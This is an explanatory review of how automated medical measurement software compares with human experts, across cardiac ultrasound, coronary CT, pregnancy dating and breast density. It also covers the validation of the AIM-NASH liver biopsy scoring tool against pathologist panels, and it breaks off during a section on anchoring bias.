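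Two methods can agree equally well with MRI and still both differ from it by several millimetres. If the differences from MRI are normally distributed with a mean of zero, the shares in the last column correspond to limits of agreement of about ±4 mm at the outflow tract, ±6 mm at the junction and ±5 mm at the sinuses. The threshold for a large miss is lower at the outflow tract because the flow calculation squares the diameter, so a reading of 22 mm instead of 20 mm overstates the flow by 21%.

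Some of the gap between ultrasound and MRI may come from the measuring convention rather than from error. *Comparison of cine cardiac magnetic resonance and echocardiography derived diameters* covers 741 people in Hamburg whose ultrasound images were measured under two conventions. Measuring between the inner edges of the wall, as on the MRI scans, gave average differences from MRI of 0.1 to 0.7 mm at the sinuses and the junction. Measuring from leading edge to leading edge, which includes one thickness of the wall, gave differences of 1.5 to 2.6 mm. A reader and a program that both follow the leading-edge convention will therefore appear to measure about 2 mm too high, which is half of what counts as a large miss.

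### Errors that come with the picture

The experts and the software worked from the same ultrasound recordings, so their differences from MRI contain the same image error:

reader − MRI = image error + reader's error − MRI's error

software − MRI = image error + software's error − MRI's error

The outflow tract is oval, for example, and an ultrasound plane that cuts it off-centre shows a diameter that is too small. If image errors of this kind have a standard deviation of 2 mm, even a perfect reading of the image will typically differ from the true diameter by about 2 mm, and only a better image can reduce that error.

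With three measurements per patient, a study can estimate how much error the reader and the software have in common:

common variance = ½ × [variance of (reader − MRI) + variance of (software − MRI) − variance of (reader − software)]

If the three standard deviations were 2.5, 2.3 and 1.5 mm, the common part would have a standard deviation of 2.2 mm, the reader's own part 1.3 mm and the software's own part 0.8 mm. The common part includes the image error, MRI's own errors and any change in the patient between the scans. Separating these takes repeat scans. Even so, a hospital could use the calculation to decide whether to spend its money on better software or better scanning, and a study like this one already has the data needed.

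### Narrowed coronary arteries

Doctors express a coronary narrowing as the percentage of its diameter that the artery has lost:

narrowing = (normal diameter − narrowest diameter) ÷ normal diameter × 100%

Doctors can measure the narrowing of a coronary artery on a CT scan or on an invasive angiogram, an X-ray film of dye injected into the artery through a catheter. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Coronary stenosis assessment*, studied 368 patients who had both tests within a month. A commercial program measured the CT scans automatically. Two senior and two junior radiologists measured the same scans by hand, and two cardiologists judged the angiograms by eye. The analysis used the mean of each pair's readings.

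The reference was quantitative coronary angiography, in which a person picks a clear view from the angiogram and software finds the edges of the artery and calculates the narrowing. The table shows how often each method agreed with this reference on whether a patient had a narrowing above the cutoff.

| Method | Cutoff of 50% | Cutoff of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Software on CT | 95.4% | 84.2% |
| Senior radiologists on CT | 86.1% | 78.3% |
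| Junior radiologists on CT | 84.0% | 71.2% |
| Cardiologists by eye on the angiogram | 89.7% | 79.6% |

In an example from Yu and colleagues, an artery was 2.6 mm wide on either side of a narrowing and 1.0 mm at the narrowest point, a narrowing of 62%. The software gave 60%, while the senior radiologists and the cardiologists gave 80%. An 80% narrowing would put the narrowest point at about 0.5 mm, so a difference of about half a millimetre moved this patient across the 70% threshold that guidelines use for deciding on a stent or bypass.

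On average, the software's per-patient readings were 1.5 points above the reference and the cardiologists' were 5.8 points above it. Individual errors were much larger. The published confidence intervals imply limits of agreement about 24 points either side of the average for the software and 27 for the cardiologists, so the software's errors were only slightly less scattered. The per-patient figures use the worst narrowing each method found, which may not be the same narrowing.

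The reference has weaknesses. The cardiologists who judged the angiograms by eye also ran the reference measurements on the same films a month later. This overlap should have favoured the visual judgements, but the CT software still came closer to the reference. The reference is also itself a program with human input, and it works from a flat view of an artery whose narrowing may be oval. Its most obvious disagreement with the CT software was over complete blockages. The reference measurements identified 25, and the CT software classified all of them as severe narrowings because it always traces a continuous channel through the artery. Yu and colleagues argue that this would rarely change treatment. Shukun Technology, which makes the software, is among the authors' affiliations.

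Another program did less well against the same kind of reference. The review *Coronary angiography* describes a test in 120 patients from three trials, in which the program found 80% of the narrowings that reduced an artery's diameter by at least half. In Yu and colleagues' study, the figure was 93% to 97%, depending on whether they counted segments, arteries or patients.

The cardiologists' overestimate may not be an error for clinical purposes, because guidelines set the 70% cutoff for visual judgement. Yu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 56 of 213 narrowings that doctors had put at 70% or more measured less than that by computer. A hospital that switched to software and kept the cutoff would unintentionally be using a stricter rule. Yu and colleagues suggest a test of blood flow when the software and the cardiologist disagree, which would at least address how the narrowing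 affects the heart.

### Dating a pregnancy

The age of a pregnancy is easiest to measure early, when fetuses of the same age are nearly the same size. A study can date a pregnancy by an early scan and, some months later, use that date to check both a sonographer's and a program's estimates of the fetus's age.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of an Integrated AI Tool to Estimate Gestational Age* (Stringer, Pokaprakarn and colleagues, 2024) compared software with sonographers in 400 pregnant women in Zambia and North Carolina. Early in each pregnancy, sonographers established a reference date by measuring the fetus from crown to rump. At later visits, on randomly chosen dates, people with one day of training swept a cheap handheld probe across the woman's abdomen without seeing any image, and software estimated the gestational age from the sweeps. Sonographers then measured the fetus's head, abdomen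 and thigh bone on an expensive machine. Nobody who took part in these visits knew the early date. The table gives the average size of each method's error in days.

| Week of pregnancy | Women | Software with novices | Sonographers | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 27 | 399 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.2 (−0.1 to 0.5) |
| 28 to 36 | 359 | 6.1 | 7.1 | −1.1 (−1.7 to −0.4) |
| 37 to 40 | 175 | 11.5 | 9.1 | 2.4 (1.2 to 3.7) |

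Stringer and colleagues set a margin of 2 days in either direction, and the software met it in the first two periods. At term the software was worse, since the whole interval is above zero, though they call the result inconclusive because the interval crosses the margin. Neither method was useful at term. The visits were spread over four weeks, so a person who always answered "39 weeks" would have been wrong by only about 7 days on average.

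The software and the sonographers assessed the same fetuses from separate scans. A fetus that is large for its age will seem older when dated by size, and fetuses vary more in size as pregnancy goes on. The software's advantage between 28 and 36 weeks may mean that it picks up signs of maturity other than size, though the study did not test this.

Many of the clinics that would use such a device have no sonographer. In the same women between 14 and 27 weeks, dating by the last menstrual period was off by an average of 7.4 days, and dating by the height of the womb by 7.1 days.

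A successor appeared in July 2026. According to AuntMinnie's *AI ultrasound model accurately estimates gestational age*, Angelica Willis of Google Research and colleagues tested a related model on 385 women in Chicago and Nairobi, again with novices holding the probe. The model's average error was 4.2 days, compared with 4.5 for the standard clinical method, and it met a non-inferiority margin of one day. The team had first adapted the model using data from 120 other women in Chicago, but it did almost as well in Nairobi. The system rejected 7.9% of sweeps in Chicago, where the novices had a handout and a short demonstration, and 1.8% in Nairobi, where they had six hours of practice.

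In early pregnancy, sonographers come closer than software to the true gestational age. Eisenkolb, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Real‐time gestational‐age estimation at 11–13 weeks using artificial intelligence*, studied 285 women at a London hospital. Two experienced sonographers each measured the crown-rump length once, and a GE Healthcare program estimated the age twice from free sweeps. The program's single estimates differed from the sonographers' average by 2.1 days. The researchers had no earlier scan to use as a reference, so they used a statistical model that treats the true age as unknown and estimates each method's error from the repeated measurements. The estimated average error was 0.8 days for a single sonographer's measurement and 1.8 days for a single automated estimate.

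Eisenkolb and colleagues attribute the fall from 2.1 to 1.8 days to the sonographers' errors, which a simple comparison counts as the software's. Judging by their own figures, these errors seem to explain the smaller part of the fall. The software also dated pregnancies about 1.3 days too young, and they excluded that bias from the 1.8 figure on the grounds that recalibration could remove it. If we work back from the published standard deviations, excluding the bias accounts for about 0.3 days of the fall, and the sonographers' errors account for about 0.1.

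The 0.8 days for sonographers also needs care, because the model defines true age as the age that crown-rump length would give on average. A fetus that is naturally long for its age therefore counts as older, and the difference is not counted as sonographer error. Pregnancies from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) could settle this because the date of conception is known, but Eisenkolb and colleagues excluded the 22 they had. They note conflicting evidence on whether such fetuses grow at the usual rate in the first trimester. If they don't, their known dates would be a poor guide to other pregnancies.

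The same GE program was more accurate on still images than on video in its developers' own tests, which Eisenkolb and colleagues cite. Its average error was 1.3 days on still images that sonographers had chosen to save and 2.5 days on 36 video clips. *Use of artificial intelligence for gestational age estimation*, a meta-analysis, found the opposite across different programs, with average errors of 4.32 days for still images and 2.55 days for blind sweeps. The studies it pooled varied so much that this difference probably has little to do with the type of image. Larger tests in ordinary clinics are on the way. *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system* is a protocol for one in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. Gazzetta, Matenga and colleagues (2026) describe another, in Zambia, in *A pilot study to implement artificial intelligence-enabled, point-of-care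 obstetric ultrasound*.

### Breast density and later cancer

Breast density is the share of the breast that is glandular and fibrous tissue rather than fat. Dense tissue looks white on a mammogram and can hide a tumour, and women with dense breasts are also more likely to develop cancer. Readers can estimate density by marking a point on a line from 0% to 100%, and they disagree widely. In *Inter-observer agreement in visual analogue scale assessment of percentage breast density*, 12 experienced readers assessed 120 cases, and two of them differed by 68 percentage points on one case.

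Expert and automated estimates of breast density can rarely be checked against a better measurement. *Artificial intelligence in mammographic phenotyping of breast cancer risk*, a review, notes that developers often use readers' grades as the reference because there are no large collections of mammograms whose true density is known. Researchers have therefore compared how well each estimate identifies women who have cancer or later develop it.

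*A comparison of five methods of measuring mammographic density* (Astley, Harkness and colleagues, 2018) tested the methods against cancer diagnoses in the Manchester screening programme. It included 366 women whose cancer was found at their first screen in the study, with density measured in the healthy breast, and 338 who had a clear first screen but were later found to have cancer. Each woman with cancer was compared with three women without it who were similar in age, weight, menopausal status and hormone use. Two readers estimated density by eye from each mammogram, and the analysis used their average. Of the other four methods, Volpara, Densitas and Quantra are automatic, while Cumulus needs a person to set the brightness above which tissue counts as dense.

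The table gives odds ratios, which compare the odds of cancer in the fifth of women with the highest density with those in the fifth with the lowest. The last column gives the concordance for later cancers, roughly the chance that a woman with cancer had a higher density than a similar woman without cancer. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Odds ratio, cancer at first screen | Odds ratio, later cancer | Concordance, later cancer |
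|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers by eye | 4.37 | 4.48 | 0.647 |
| Volpara | 2.42 | 2.87 | 0.575 |
| Densitas | 2.17 | 2.34 | 0.587 |
| Cumulus | 2.12 | not measured | not measured |
| Quantra | 1.02 | 1.32 | 0.543 |

The readers did clearly better than any of the programs, despite their disagreements. They are very unlikely to have been reacting to the tumours, since the result was the same on mammograms taken before the diagnosis. Astley and colleagues suspect that readers respond to the pattern and position of the dense tissue as well as its amount.

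The ranking of the programs is less certain. An earlier London study, which Astley and colleagues discuss, found an odds ratio of 8.26 for Volpara and 3.94 for Quantra. It used older versions of both programs and took its cancer patients from a hospital and its healthy women from a screening service, so the two groups may have differed in more than cancer. Volpara's odds ratio was 8.26 in London but 2.4 in another city, so one study's odds ratio can't be taken as a property of the software.

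A newer program, MAI-VAS, closes the gap with a single reader. It is a neural network that its Manchester developers trained on readers' marks. Romanov, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing percent breast density assessments of an AI-based method*, tested it on 1,328 women. The limits of agreement were about −29 to +31 points between two readers and −22 to +21 between the program and one reader. Concordance with cancer was 0.628 for the program and 0.624 for one reader, a difference well within the intervals of about 0.03 either way.

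Those two results are hard to reconcile. If the errors are independent, the limits imply an error of about 11 points for a reader and 2 for the program. The 2-point figure excludes any error the program learned from its readers, so it doesn't show how well the program measures dense tissue, but it does suggest that the program comes close to the average of a large panel of readers. That average should predict cancer better than one inconsistent reader. Agreement among the Manchester readers (an ICC of 0.69) implies that removing all their random error would raise 0.624 to roughly 0.65. The program may miss some of what readers see, or the study may be too small to show the gain, since 0.65 lies within the program's interval.

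### Why predicting an outcome is not measuring accurately

A measurement can be badly wrong and still predict well. Adding 15 percentage points to every woman's density doesn't change the women's order, so the odds ratio and the concordance stay the same. But a clinic that offers extra scans to every woman above 50% would then also offer them to women whose true density is between 35% and 50%.

A reader's estimate of breast density can also predict cancer better when it is less accurate. Suppose two women both have a density of 30%, but one has a pattern associated with cancer. A reader who puts her density at 40% is wrong by 10 points but has improved the prediction. Something like this may have happened in Manchester. AuntMinnie's *Matakina touts volumetric breast density study at RSNA*, a 2013 trade report, describes a Californian comparison in which Volpara's measurement of dense tissue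 volume correlated better with MRI than those of other commercial programs. The comparison did not include readers, but Volpara's agreement with MRI evidently did not make it better than readers at predicting cancer.

The right test depends on how density is used. If it is used only to sort women by risk, prediction matters and the amount of white tissue is only a means to it. BI-RADS, the radiologists' official reporting scale, has moved in this direction. Since 2013 its density categories have been based on how likely the tissue is to hide a tumour, instead of on a percentage as before.

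Treatment creates a further problem when the outcome is death. *Association of echocardiographic findings with mortality* (Merin, Perelman Moran and colleagues, 2026) compared human and automated heart measurements by how well they predicted death within a year among hospital patients. Doctors normally act on the human measurement. If a low LVEF leads to treatment that saves the patient, the human measurement looks like a poor predictor even though it was correct. The automated measurement is less affected where it differs from the one the doctors saw.

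*AI echocardiographic analysis and mortality prediction in hospitalized patients*, the software vendor's summary of the result, reports that the software and human readers predicted mortality comparably. The software did better once the analysis included its measurement of strain, which is how much the heart muscle shortens. That is a good reason to measure strain, but it is not evidence that the software measures anything more accurately than a reader, because strain was added only to the software's side of the comparison.

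### Where software came out ahead

Software did best against people who judged by eye, as cardiologists do when they look at a narrowing, or who applied a formula for the average patient to one who may not be average, as sonographers do when they date a fetus at 32 weeks. It did no better than a trained person measuring one well-defined length, such as crown-rump length or the width of the sinuses. This pattern seems sensible, but it rests on a handful of studies, and pregnancies at term don't fit it.

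Training may matter as much as the task. Stringer and colleagues' program learned from pregnancies that its developers had dated by each woman's first scan. For some women that was the study scan itself, but others had been scanned earlier in pregnancy, and dates from those earlier scans gave the program a chance to do better than the sonographers' later measurements. MAI-VAS learned from readers and performed about as well as one of them, as one would expect if programs learn some of the errors of the readers who train them. None of these studies tested this by training the same program both ways.

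The studies do not support a general ranking of readers and software, partly because the human readers differ so much between studies. Yu and colleagues averaged two readers, each of whom would probably do worse alone, and Eisenkolb and colleagues used certified sonographers at a specialist centre, whose skill few clinics could match. A method that is more accurate on average can also be badly wrong for an individual patient. In the coronary study, the software came closer on average but was still more than 30 points from the reference in 4% of the narrowed segments. Between 14 and 27 weeks of pregnancy, novices using software matched the sonographers overall, but the novices misdated about one pregnancy in eleven by more than a week, and the sonographers about one in thirteen.

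## How was an automated liver biopsy score validated against pathologists?

In trials of drugs for fatty liver disease, success depends on grades that pathologists assign by eye. No better measurement exists to settle disagreements between pathologists, so software that assigns the same grades can be tested only against them. AIM-NASH, a program from the Boston company PathAI, was tested this way on an unusually large scale. In February 2025 the European Medicines Agency qualified it, meaning that the agency accepted it for a specific use, grading biopsies in drug trials. The agency said this was its first such opinion on a method based on AI. The FDA also qualified it on 8 December that year (FDA, 2025).

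### What pathologists grade

The disease is metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), known until recently as NASH. Fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring, which can progress to cirrhosis and liver cancer. A pathologist examines two stained slices of a needle biopsy. The first slice shows three features:

- fat (steatosis), graded 0 to 3
- inflammation inside the liver's lobules, graded 0 to 3
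- ballooning, a swelling of liver cells, graded 0 to 2

Their sum is an activity score from 0 to 8. The second slice, stained to show scar tissue, is used to stage scarring (fibrosis) from 0 (none) to 4 (cirrhosis).

Trials mainly enrol patients with an activity score of at least 4 and scarring of stage 2 or above, and repeat the biopsy after months of treatment. One common definition of success is that scarring has fallen by one stage without the disease becoming more active. Another is that the steatohepatitis has resolved, with no ballooning and an inflammation grade of 0 or 1, and scarring is no worse. A single grade can therefore decide whether a patient enters the trial and whether the drug appears to have worked.

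Pathologists often disagree with each other when scoring liver biopsies. The European Medicines Agency cites a 2019 study by Kleiner and colleagues in which the average weighted kappa between pathologists was 0.77 for fat, 0.75 for scarring, 0.54 for ballooning and 0.46 for inflammation. In a 2020 study by Davison and colleagues, the corresponding figures were 0.61, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.33. When pathologists reread biopsies in published studies that the agency quotes, they repeated their own grade about 72% of the time for fat and scarring, 70% for ballooning and 55% for inflammation.

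These errors make a drug look less effective than it is. Suppose 40% of patients improve on a drug and 20% on a placebo. If the grading detects 80% of the patients who improved and wrongly counts 10% of the others as improved, the trial will record response rates of 38% and 24%. The difference shrinks from 20 percentage points to 14, so the trial needs about twice as many patients to detect it.

### Training on pathologists' marks and grades

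*AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* (Iyer, Juyal and colleagues, 2024) describes how PathAI built the program, called AIM-MASH after the disease's new name. Pathologists first outlined examples of each feature on digital slides. They made 103,579 outlines, or 116,346 by the regulator's count. PathAI used these outlines to train neural networks that label every pixel as fat, inflammation, ballooned cell, scar or something else.

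A second network turns this map into a grade. The program groups the pixels into a few thousand patches and links each patch to its five nearest neighbours, so the network can use how the tissue is arranged as well as how much of it there is. PathAI trained this network on grades from eight pathologists, according to Iyer and colleagues, or ten, according to the regulator.

Some pathologists habitually grade higher than others, so PathAI estimated a set of corrections for each pathologist while training the network. Suppose the network estimates a biopsy's fat at 1.7, on a scale where values from 1 to 2 mean grade 1. If one pathologist tends to grade 0.4 higher than the rest, the network adds 0.4 during training, gets 2.1 and predicts that this pathologist will give grade 2. PathAI discarded the corrections after training, so the finished program reports grade 1. This method removes differences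 between the pathologists but not habits that they share.

The training slides came largely from drug trials, which enrol few people with mild disease. Only 3.6% of the slides stained for scarring were at stage 0 and 4.5% at stage 1, compared with 35% at stage 4. PathAI compensated by showing the network the rarer grades more often than they occurred in the slides.

### The three-way comparison

An early test used 250 biopsies that the software had not been trained on. PathAI compared the software with the median grade of three pathologists, but compared the pathologists with one another. For ballooning, the software's kappa was 0.49 and the pathologists' was 0.39. The difference in references favoured the software, because the median is less noisy than one pathologist's grade.

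The later studies compared both with the same independent panel. Pulaski, Harrison and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool*, explain how the panel worked. Two pathologists graded each biopsy, and a third arbitrated without knowing their grades. If the third agreed with neither, all three discussed the case, and the third pathologist's grade stood in the rare cases where they still disagreed. Two such panels shared the work, with five different people between them. Other pathologists then graded the same biopsies on their own, so that the investigators could calculate

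difference = kappa (software and panel) − kappa (individual pathologist and panel)

The software passed as "no worse" if the whole 95% confidence interval for this difference lay above −0.1. All the kappas used linear weights.

PathAI gave two reasons for setting the margin at 0.1. Scales that describe kappa in words usually have steps of 0.2, so 0.1 is half a step. Kappas between different pairs of PathAI's pathologists also varied by 0.08 to 0.18, depending on the feature. Neither reason shows that a loss of 0.1 in kappa would be harmless in a trial. The margin is also far more lenient for some features than for others. Individual pathologists had a kappa of only 0.30 for inflammation in the largest study, so software with a kappa not much above 0.20 could have passed.

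### The software on its own

The first main study tested the software, working without a pathologist, on 607 biopsy samples from three trials. The table gives each kappa for agreement with the panel.

| Feature | Software | Individual pathologists | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.679 | 0.724 | −0.045 (−0.095 to 0.006) |
| Inflammation | 0.412 | 0.402 | 0.010 (−0.063 to 0.104) |
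| Ballooning | 0.597 | 0.430 | 0.168 (0.098 to 0.252) |
| Scarring | 0.654 | 0.630 | 0.024 (−0.023 to 0.088) |

The software was clearly better than individual pathologists at matching the panel on ballooning, and it met the margin on everything else, though only just for fat. In FALCON 1, one of the three trials, the difference for fat was −0.104 (interval −0.178 to −0.022), but the study was too small to test each trial separately.

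PathAI also tested the software's consistency. Running it repeatedly on one stored image always gave the same grades, as expected. For a more useful test, PathAI had about 145 slides rescanned, first on three days with one scanner and then at three sites.

| Feature | Same scanner, different days | Different sites | Two pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 93% | 86% | 70% |
| Inflammation | 96% | 85% | 45% |
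| Ballooning | 96% | 91% | 56% |
| Scarring | 93% | 87% | 62% |

PathAI aimed to show that agreement exceeded 85%. The software met this target on all four features when the scanner stayed the same, but only on ballooning when the site changed. The other three features missed it because their confidence intervals extended down to about 80%. PathAI attributed some of the variation in scarring scores to slides from one trial that were faded and several years old.

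The last column makes the software look somewhat better than it should, because it compares different people, while the other columns compare one program with itself. A fairer comparison is with pathologists re-reading their own slides. They agreed with their first readings 55% to 72% of the time, and the software still did much better. But if different laboratories scanned a trial patient's first and second biopsies, scanning alone could move roughly one patient in eight to a different scarring stage. Most such changes would not affect enrolment, since the sites agreed 94% of the time on whether activity was above the usual cutoff and 99% of the time on whether the patient had cirrhosis.

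Because all of these scans used the same glass slides, they don't show how much the grades would change if a laboratory cut and stained a fresh slice, or if a doctor took the biopsy from another part of the liver.

### With a pathologist reviewing the scores

The largest study tested the software as trials would use it. It included 1,501 biopsies from three trials, two of which had also supplied biopsies for the standalone study. Six pathologists reviewed the software's grades, producing one final assisted grade per biopsy, and eight others graded without the software. The last column of the table shows the software's kappa before any pathologist reviewed its grades.

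| Feature | Assisted | Individual pathologists | Difference (95% interval) | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.677 | 0.674 | 0.003 (−0.026 to 0.038) | 0.675 |
| Inflammation | 0.419 | 0.297 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) | 0.416 |
| Ballooning | 0.563 | 0.414 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) | 0.562 |
| Scarring | 0.653 | 0.645 | 0.008 (−0.026 to 0.039) | 0.636 |

Software-assisted grades matched the panel's better than individual pathologists' grades did on inflammation and ballooning, and about equally well on fat and scarring. They also matched better on the combinations of grades that trials use. On whether steatohepatitis had resolved, agreement with the panel (kappa) was 0.53 with the software and 0.37 without it.

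The software's advantage on inflammation is less convincing than it looks in the table. Its kappa was almost the same in both studies (0.412 in the first, 0.416 in the second), and its advantage grew because the individual pathologists' kappa fell from 0.402 to 0.297. When the European Medicines Agency asked about this, PathAI replied that the second study was larger and drew on different trials, and that the pathologists' percentage agreement with the panel had held steady. The agency accepted this answer, but the percentages it quotes are for scarring, so they don't explain the fall in agreement on inflammation.

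Reviewing the software's grades changed very little, as the last column shows, largely because of the study's rules. A pathologist who differed from the software by one grade still accepted its grade. The biopsy went to a second pathologist, and to a discussion if necessary, only when the difference was two grades or more. Reviewers differed from the software by one grade in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two in fewer than 2%. The rule is meant to keep individual habits out of the results, but a one-grade difference can decide whether a patient is judged to have responded to a drug.

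When several assisted pathologists reviewed the same 79 biopsies, kappa between them was above 0.9 for every feature and exactly 1 for inflammation. Between pairs of unassisted pathologists, kappa for inflammation ranged from −0.05 to 0.47. The assisted pathologists had all started from the same grade and could change it only if they thought it was wrong by at least two, so their agreement is not evidence that they independently saw the same thing. It does show that a trial using assisted pathologists would get more consistent grades.

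### Is a single pathologist the right comparator?

Many trials already use several pathologists for each biopsy because one is too unreliable. AIM-NASH and one reviewing pathologist would replace that panel. The European Medicines Agency therefore objected that matching a single pathologist was of limited relevance and that the software's agreement with the panel mattered more.

PathAI responded with a further analysis, which Pulaski and colleagues report. The company took the median of the individual pathologists' grades for each biopsy, in effect creating a second panel, and measured how well that panel agreed with the first. The last column below shows how well two panels of three agreed in a separate study of 100 biopsies by Sanyal and colleagues (2021), which the agency cites.

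| Feature | Assisted pathologist and panel | Second panel and panel | Two panels in Sanyal's study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Inflammation | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Ballooning | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Scarring | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The software has no advantage over a panel of pathologists on inflammation and almost none on ballooning, and it does worse than the panel on fat and scarring. It outperformed individual pathologists partly because their scores contain random error, and taking the panel's median removes much of that error.

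Pulaski and colleagues report that all four features stayed within the margin of 0.1, and the regulator called the result reassuring. Scarring was close to the limit: the paper gives the difference as −0.09, although the two kappas are only 0.07 apart. In the main comparison, the confidence intervals for fat and scarring extended about 0.03 below the estimate. If they were as wide here, the lower end would be about −0.10 for fat and between −0.10 and −0.12 for scarring, so neither would clearly pass the main study's test. PathAI also ran this analysis only after the regulator raised the objection. The evidence supports replacing a single pathologist with the software and, for inflammation and ballooning, replacing a panel. A panel is probably still somewhat better for scarring, which predicts patients' long-term health better than the other features do.

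A trial might reasonably accept that loss. Panels take time and money, and a program that applies the same standard to every biopsy may detect a change more reliably than people whose scoring habits drift. But the kappas with the panel don't test this argument about consistency.

The regulator also asked why the kappas were lower than some published ones. For scarring, the software's kappa was 0.65, compared with 0.75 and 0.84 in two studies by Kleiner and colleagues. Part of the confusion arose because Sanyal and colleagues had wrongly labelled Kleiner's linear-weighted kappas as quadratic. The weighting matters because the grades from Sanyal's two panels give a kappa for scarring of 0.82 with quadratic weights and 0.71 with linear ones. A gap remained after the label was corrected, but unassisted pathologists in PathAI's study also had low kappas, at 0.645 for scarring. This suggests a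 better explanation, that the biopsies were harder to grade or the pathologists less uniform in their grading, rather than that the software was at fault.

### What counts as a ballooned cell?

The software can display a coloured map of the features it finds, so a reviewer can see where a grade came from. To test this map, three liver pathologists each examined 160 small squares of tissue for each feature and judged whether the map had missed or overstated anything. The whole confidence interval for each feature's success rate had to be above 85%.

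The map failed on ballooning. It captured enough of the ballooned cells in 87% of the squares that contained them, but the interval ran from 83% to 91%. The three pathologists' verdicts differed widely, with success rates of 96%, 94% and 72%. The third pathologist saw ballooning in 111 squares, while the other two saw it in 92 and 71. All three saw it in only 65 of the 118 squares where at least one did. PathAI found that the third pathologist was counting a type of cell that neither the other two nor the software classed as ballooned.

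The regulator acknowledged that the test had formally failed but did not treat this as an obstacle, because the map is an optional aid. The failure does affect how to interpret the software's best score, which was for ballooning. The software outperformed individual pathologists by the widest margin on this feature, but it is also the one experts agree least about how to identify. The higher kappa with the panel shows only that the software's scores match the panel's idea of a ballooned cell more closely than most individual pathologists' scores do.

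Another panel might have graded differently. PathAI points out in its *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* (2023) that two conservative pathologists would agree on lower ballooning grades than two less conservative ones. PathAI also recruited both the panel and the pathologists who supplied the training grades from its own network of contractors. If members of that network share grading habits, the software will have learned those habits and the panel will have counted them as correct.

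### Mild disease and missing grades

Mild disease was as scarce in the test data as in the training data. In the study of 1,501 biopsies, about a dozen had no scarring (0.9%) and about a dozen had no inflammation (0.8%). PathAI argued that trials rarely enrol such patients. The regulator accepted this in part, but noted that adding more patients whom trials had screened and turned away would have helped.

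An effective drug moves patients towards the mild end of the scale, so a successful trial would produce the grades that have been tested least. The software was weaker at these grades. When separating stages 0 and 1 from the rest, assisted pathologists had a kappa of 0.50 with the panel, compared with 0.54 for individual pathologists. The interval for the difference extended to −0.13, beyond the margin, though this was a secondary analysis. The software also identified 9 percentage points more of the biopsies that the panel had put at stage 2 or 3 than individual pathologists did, but correctly excluded 9 points fewer of the others. A trial that used it would therefore enrol some patients whom a panel would have turned away. The regulator did not settle whether this was chance or a lasting tendency.

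Missing grades mattered less. The main analyses left out biopsies that someone had been unable to grade, which could have removed the hardest cases. Fewer than 4% lacked a panel grade, and fewer than 4% lacked an assisted one. At the regulator's request, PathAI replaced missing grades with extreme values. In the harshest version, it replaced each missing software grade with the one furthest from the panel's, and each missing pathologist's grade with the panel's own. The assisted results still met the margin for every feature. The only failure was for fat in the smaller standalone study, where the *p*-value rose to 0.052, above the 0.025 threshold in the study's plan. PathAI notes that no software grades were missing from that study, so the failure came entirely from counting the pathologists' missing grades as matches with the panel. Biopsies without a panel grade were still excluded because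 there was nothing to compare them with.

### Regrading finished trials

PathAI and several drug companies also ran the software on biopsies from finished trials, without a reviewing pathologist. One was an early trial of resmetirom, which later became the first drug approved for MASH. By the software's grades, the activity score fell by at least two points in 41% of treated patients and 19% of those on placebo. The corresponding figures were 56% and 26% by the grades of the trial's central pathologist, and 42% and 19% by those of a second pathologist. All three sets of grades showed a statistically significant benefit.

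In FALCON 1, a trial of the drug pegbelfermin, the software's grades showed an effect but the pathologists' grades did not. Less random error in the software's grades may have let a real effect show, or the result may have been a false positive, since nobody has independently established whether the drug worked. In a trial of semaglutide, the response rose more steadily with dose when the software did the grading, but the lower doses looked less effective. The European Medicines Agency was reassured that the software made results look better in some cases and worse in others, which is evidence against a bias in favour of drugs.

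An automated score can find more responders without measuring a drug's effect any better. Iyer and colleagues used software to regrade a trial of two drugs given together, and found that scarring had improved in 27% of treated patients, compared with 19% by the central pathologist's grades. But the software also found more responders in the placebo group, so the odds of improvement on treatment were 2.2 times those on placebo under both sets of grades. Neither result was statistically significant.

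The software can be checked against patients' later outcomes, which don't depend on any pathologist's reading. Iyer and colleagues tested a version of its scarring score that uses decimals instead of whole stages, in patients who started at stage 3. Given one patient who later developed cirrhosis and one who did not, the decimal score ranked the first higher about 66% of the time, compared with 59% for the software's whole stages. This suggests that whole stages leave out useful information. However, the comparison did not include pathologists' stages, and both regulators qualified the software only for the standard grades.

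### The conditions

The European opinion covers choosing patients and judging results from their biopsies in phase 2 and phase 3 trials, but not diagnosis in ordinary clinics. One central pathologist must check that each sample is good enough to grade, look for signs of other disease, and accept or reject each of the software's four scores. The FDA likewise makes pathologists fully responsible for the final interpretation. It describes the assisted results as similar to those of individual pathologists, whereas Pulaski and colleagues report superiority for two of the four features.

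Laboratories must scan the slides on an Aperio AT2 scanner because the validation studies used no other model. The European Medicines Agency also recommends that future validation include pathologists from outside the United States, where PathAI generated all of its validation data. It advises drug companies to check whether a drug's apparent effect changes when they use the software's original scores for biopsies where a pathologist rejected those scores.

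The opinion applies only to the current, locked version of the software. PathAI had already made three small revisions, which it classed as low risk, and the regulator was concerned that small changes could add up. The regulator also warned that a program's performance can decline without any revision, as scanners, laboratory procedures and patients change. It acknowledged that no established method exists for managing this. For now, a company that uses AIM-NASH in a trial must document the software's performance and every change to it when it applies to sell the drug. PathAI may have to seek qualification again after a major change.

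## What changes when the expert sees the automated value first?

The pathologists who reviewed AIM-NASH's grades seldom changed them, largely because the study's rules required them to accept any difference of one grade. Readers who are free to change an automated value also tend to stay close to it. Psychologists call this effect of a first value on later judgement *anchoring*.

Anchoring biases any study that measures the software's error by how much experts correct its values. Suppose a patient's true LVEF is 40%, and a cardiologist working alone would record 42%. The software gives 50%, and the cardiologist, who sees that value first, settles on 46%. The study then records a 4-point error for the software, although its value was 8 points from the cardiologist's independent judgement and 10 from the truth. The cardiologist's own error has also grown from 2 points to 6, which the study's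 data don't show.

If the reader gives the first value a weight *w* between 0 and 1, then

final value = *w* × first value + (1 − *w*) × independent judgement
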